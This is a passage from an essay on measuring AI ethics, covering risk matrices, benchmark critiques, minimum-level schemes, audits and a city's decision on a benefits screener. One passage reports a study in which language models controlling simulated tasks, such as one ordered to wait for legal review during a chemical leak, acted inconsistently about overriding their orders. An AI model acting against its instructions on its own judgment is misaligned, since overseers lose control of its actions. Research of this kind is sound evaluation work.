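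Krisper notes that assessors also tend to avoid the extremes of a scale, so a very severe harm may be rated a level too low. The Society of Petroleum Engineers lists this "centering bias" among the known deficiencies of matrices in its summary of a review of 30 papers that recommended them.

Designers can fix some of these problems. In the UK's National Risk Register, each level of likelihood is five times the one below, so a fall from level 5 to level 4 removes far more risk than a fall from 2 to 1. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*) found that readers understood such a matrix better when its levels were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Matrices were not always clearer than a short paragraph of text. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) ties the cells to probability forecasts,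 so forecasters can check afterwards how good their warnings were.

Krisper would abandon matrices and estimate everything in real quantities. That is good advice for fuel and for the number of people whose money arrives late, but it helps less with humiliation, which has no unit. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts that matrices have many limitations but still finds them very effective for getting quick results in a well-run workshop. The city can use its grid that way to find where assessors disagree, as long as nobody treats the colour of a cell as the decision.

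### Can anyone measure how ethical a system is?

The problems so far concern arithmetic. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) make a more basic objection in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, arguing that it is impossible to build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is, however carefully one combines the results.

1. A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric for comparing a model's outputs with the right answers, which computer scientists call the ground truth.
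2. For a benchmark of ethics, the ground truth would have to say which decision is in fact morally right. If it says something else, such as what most people in a survey preferred, the benchmark measures agreement with the survey.
3. Anyone who claims to have such a ground truth therefore assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and also assumes that people can find out what these facts are.
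4. Philosophers dispute moral realism. Some think moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think they are all false. AI researchers are not entitled to take realism for granted, and if it is false there is nothing to measure against.
5. Even if realism is true, a dataset can't cover the endless variety of situations a system may meet. The rare ones it leaves out may be those in which a wrong decision does most damage.

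Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A manufacturer could train a car on the answers, test it against them, score well and advertise the car as more ethical than a competitor's. The score would measure only how closely the car's choices matched the players'. The game also relies on moral dilemmas, which philosophers design to expose conflicts between theories and which have no agreed right answer.

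LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a benchmark's subject doesn't need to exist, since a benchmark can test whether a vision system recognises unicorns. They respond that pictures of unicorns do exist and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. Similar data on morality would record conventions or preferences, so a company that reported the result as "ethics" would be misdescribing it.

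The argument is convincing against a claim such as "this model is 84 percent ethical", but less convincing as a proof that such measurement is impossible. The fourth step shows that researchers have assumed something disputed, not that the assumption is false. The fifth applies to every benchmark, including those for medical images, and nobody concludes that diagnostic accuracy is impossible to measure. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the stakes are higher in ethics, but that is only a reason to trust a score less. Some philosophers who reject realism still think that moral judgements can be better or worse supported, so it is not obvious that only a realist can speak of right answers.

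A weaker claim is enough for most of what an assessor needs: an ethical score means something only relative to stated values and a stated setting. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves propose something close to this. They want researchers to stop asking whether a system is ethical and to say which values it follows and whose they are. Under the weaker claim, the city can report that the screener delayed 600 correct claims and that the city regards such delays as bad. A resident who rejects every theory of moral truth can still check the number of delays and argue about whether they are bad.

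Another response is to test something that every moral view requires. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine advanced language models control of simulated tasks with no agreed right answer. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site had orders to wait for legal review while a chemical leak grew. The researchers checked four things:

- whether the model's choice stayed the same when they reworded the case
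- whether the choice moved in only one direction as the possible harm increased
- whether the model chose consistently when it saw the same case again, instead of acting about half the time
- whether it avoided an option that everyone affected and everyone in authority opposed

None of the models managed this across all three tasks. Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points.

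*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) also tests for stability, in this case of the moral features a model notices. It objects that using one language model to grade another without agreed answers amounts to "having the students mark each other's homework". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts, including whether the model recognises that it lacks information. But somebody still has to judge what good reasoning is, so this approach is more exposed to LaCroix and Luccioni's objection.

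Stability tests avoid most of that objection, but they measure less. A model that always let the chemicals leak could do well on the first three conditions. Libert and colleagues accept this and call their conditions a floor. The tests also aren't wholly neutral, because someone has to decide which changes to a case are morally irrelevant. They would be easy for the screener to pass, because software that calculates a risk score from fixed data gives the same answer every time, including for the 600 people it wrongly flags.

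### Alternatives to a total

If the city does without a total, it needs some other way to get from several results to one decision.

| Method | What happens to X and Y | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The city reports 5, 1, 4 and 3, 3, 3 | Readers may add up the scores themselves |
| Minimum levels | If every score must be at least 2, Y passes and X fails | Someone has to choose the minimum |
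| Veto | A named body can refuse either system, whatever its scores | The body may never dare to refuse |
| Label | Each system carries three grades, and buyers choose | Buyers may accept a very low grade |
| Deliberation | People discuss whether anyone can repair X's effect on rights | It is slow, and insiders may dominate |

Minimum levels give the same result however the levels are labelled, because "at least the second level" means the same thing whether they are called 1 to 5 or 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10. A high score elsewhere also can't make up for a failure, which fits the rule in human rights assessment against averaging across rights. The drawback is that a minimum ignores differences above it, so Y would also pass with scores of 2, 2 and 2.

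Several recent schemes combine a total score with minimum scores. *AgentAudit* (2026) rates AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, by a weighted sum of ten scores. If the score for security, faithful use of tools or integrity of execution is 29.9 or less out of 100, the total cannot exceed 30. The cap stops high scores elsewhere from making up for a very low score in one of these areas, but raising a security score from 29.9 to 30 can remove the cap. Nobody has yet calibrated the default weights against evidence.

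The AI Pluralism Index (2025) also averages its scores, and it counts the middle of three levels as half the top one. But for public purchasing, it recommends a minimum score for each area as well as for the total. It also sets a minimum for how much of the evidence is available, which is a good idea for the screener. The city has never asked whether a delayed payment caused anyone to lose their flat, and that missing information should not be counted as a zero.

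A veto is useful for harms that nobody anticipated, because a minimum level applies only to the questions in the assessment. For example, a committee member who hears that applicants have stopped seeking help can object even if no question covers it. To keep vetoes from being arbitrary, the city could require the committee to give its reasons publicly and say what change would satisfy it.

### AstraZeneca's audit and a rating for investors

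The fullest account of deliberation in practice is *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022), which followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit of its AI. The company, with more than 76,000 employees, had adopted five principles in November 2020 and had a board to review high-risk uses. An outside firm examined how the company managed AI in general and looked closely at selected projects. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, even though nobody tested a model.

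The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of working through a checklist. Mökander and Floridi, who sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people, thought the best moments came when the company's experts and the auditors argued about how to measure a property. They concluded that the main purpose of metrics is to "spark ethical deliberation", inform design and make a system's values visible, not to decide whether the system is ethical.

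The evidence for this is limited because it comes from one company, which funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and because the researchers did not try to measure the audit's effect on the AI systems. The audit was meant for the company's own decision-makers, so the deliberation the researchers describe took place among people who build, buy or check AI. Some of those people also lacked the facts they needed. Discussing fairness is of little help when nobody involved can get the data, and one employee had asked without success for details of the data a supplier had used to train a system.

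In *AI Human Impact*, a working draft, Brusseau (2020) proposes giving companies that depend on AI a single score for investors to use. An analyst scores nine indicators from 0 to 2, with 1 meaning neutral or not relevant. The three that concern personal freedom (autonomy, dignity and privacy) count double, so the maximum is 24 points, and dividing the total by 2.4 gives a score out of 10. Brusseau says that the scores turn into "objective investment guidance".

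The sum is easy to check, but calling it objective is an overstatement. A company that scored 0 for dignity and full marks for everything else would get 8.3 out of 10, or 9.2 if the zero were for safety. One of the nine indicators is performance, on the reasoning that more accurate and efficient AI is ethically better. A convenient product can therefore earn points that offset those it loses for treating people as objects. Brusseau also admits that no company reports on autonomy, so the analyst has to judge whether a product opens up a user's choices or narrows them.

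Investors have a reason to want a total, since they may be comparing hundreds of companies and can't spend 14 weeks on each. A wrong rating costs them some return, and they can also look at individual indicators, as Brusseau suggests. The city has far less justification for a total, because it is deciding about one system, and the people a mistake would harm have no say in the rating and can't apply elsewhere.

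### When people work to the score

Once a score has consequences, people start working to improve the score itself. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Havrda and Rakova write that metrics "inherently lead to gaming", and want assessors to use a broader set of tools. LaCroix and Luccioni add that when a poor benchmark becomes the target, companies will advertise progress in something the benchmark never measured.

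In the screener's second year, for example, the city met its deadline for appeals by rejecting all of them, and nobody falsified a record. This is probably the most common kind of gaming, and auditors who look only for false entries won't find it.

Minimum levels also encourage gaming. If the screener must score 60 for transparency, the easiest way to raise a score of 57 is to argue for weighting the questions differently, which would not help any applicant. The city can make this harder by freezing the questions and weights for a year at a time and, when it changes them, publishing the scores under both the old and new versions. It can also pair every measure of procedure with a measure of outcome, such as the share of justified appeals that succeed. An auditor should check some files at random without warning, and nobody's bonus should depend on the result.

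### Who signs, who is heard and whether anything stops

The person who signs the decision should be able to stop the system, should not gain from keeping it, and should have to answer for the choice in public. The head of benefits meets only the first condition, because they bought the screener for its promised savings and caused the failure in appeals. The provider meets none of them. An elected councillor is a better choice, and a politician also made the decision in Amsterdam.

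The applicants' role is harder to settle. Havrda and Rakova want repeated involvement, not a single consultation, and the city could set up a paid panel of people whom the model has flagged. If the panel can only advise, officials may ignore it. If it can block the screener by itself, a small group would be deciding for other applicants and for taxpayers. As a compromise, the panel could delay a decision for a month, and the councillor would have to answer its objections in writing. The panel will still lack people who gave up their claims, so the city should try to reach some of them through advice centres.

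It is difficult to establish whether assessments ever stop a project. The clearest case is Amsterdam's, but that project ended only after a disappointing pilot, and earlier paper assessments had let it go ahead. The Catalan assessments led to design changes, and a court ruled against the Dutch fraud system SyRI. These cases are too few to give a rate. Published cases may understate the effect, because an organisation that drops an idea after an early assessment has little reason to announce it. They may also overstate it, because projects end for many reasons. Mökander and Floridi cite a study in which more than 70 percent of drug development projects ended within a year. When projects end that often, almost any review could be credited with a cancellation.

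The city can at least keep a register of every assessment and the decision that followed, including those for projects it abandoned. If all 50 assessments in the register had led to approval, the council should ask what result would have led to a refusal, although the approvals alone would not prove that the assessments were worthless.

### The decision on the benefits screener

Suppose a manager insists on a single overall score for the second year. Accountability scores 100, and the two assessors' transparency scores average 70. For bias, the manager uses the ratio of unflagged shares, which gives 89. The levels for the three rights, converted to a scale from 0 (very high impact) to 100 (low impact), average 33. The average of these four scores is 73, above a pass mark of 60.

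The city sets minimums instead.

| Minimum | Second-year result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Letters give the main reason for the flag | One assessor says yes, the other no | Disputed |
| At least half of justified appeals succeed | 0 of 90 | Fails |
| No right has a very high level of impact | Effective remedy is very high | Fails |
| No more than 6 percent of correct claims delayed in either group | 5.6 percent in A, 12.5 percent in B | Fails |

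The screener can't continue as it is. But switching it off wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because caseworkers would then choose whom to investigate, and the city has never measured their mistakes. After hearing from the oversight committee and the applicants' panel, the councillor responsible for welfare signs the following decision.

1. No payment stops because of a flag alone. A caseworker must first write down a specific reason to doubt the claim.
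2. Appeals officers go back to telephoning applicants and checking their payslips, with enough staff to finish within 30 days.
3. The city apologises to the 90 people who wrongly lost their appeals and repays costs such as bank charges and late fees on rent.
4. Letters state the reason for the flag in words that a test group, including people who read with difficulty, can explain back.
5. There is no separate threshold for group B unless lawyers confirm that it would be legal. Meanwhile investigators check random unflagged claims from both groups, and caseworkers judge a sample without seeing the model's result.
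6. Permission ends after 12 months unless the councillor renews it. It ends sooner if the city delays more than 100 correct claims, or finds that a delay has cost someone a home.

If results match the trial, about 60 people a year with correct claims will still face delays. If the delays are split between the groups as before, they will affect 40 people in group A (0.6 percent of correct claims) and 20 in group B (1.3 percent). Both rates are well below the limit, but group B's is still more than twice as high, and the model will still send investigators to that group more often. The city set its limit on delays because they do the most damage. Someone more concerned about suspicion would have set the limit on flags, and the screener would still fail that test.

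With so few delays, perhaps nine people with correct claims will appeal each year. Nine appeals are too few to give a reliable success rate, so the auditor will read every rejected appeal.

The city could have spared those 60 people too by paying everyone until the investigation ended. It would then have paid out more on wrong claims, some of it to people who had made honest mistakes and would later have to pay it back. The city does not know how much money is involved, and the councillor has asked for an estimate within six months. But even an exact figure would not settle who should bear the risk while a claim is being investigated. The councillor decided that public funds should bear most of it, because the city can absorb a wrong payment more easily than a tenant can absorb a missed rent payment, and that some applicants should wait when there is a specific reason to doubt their claims.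 The councillor could not derive that judgement from the measurements, and will have to defend it to the people who wait.
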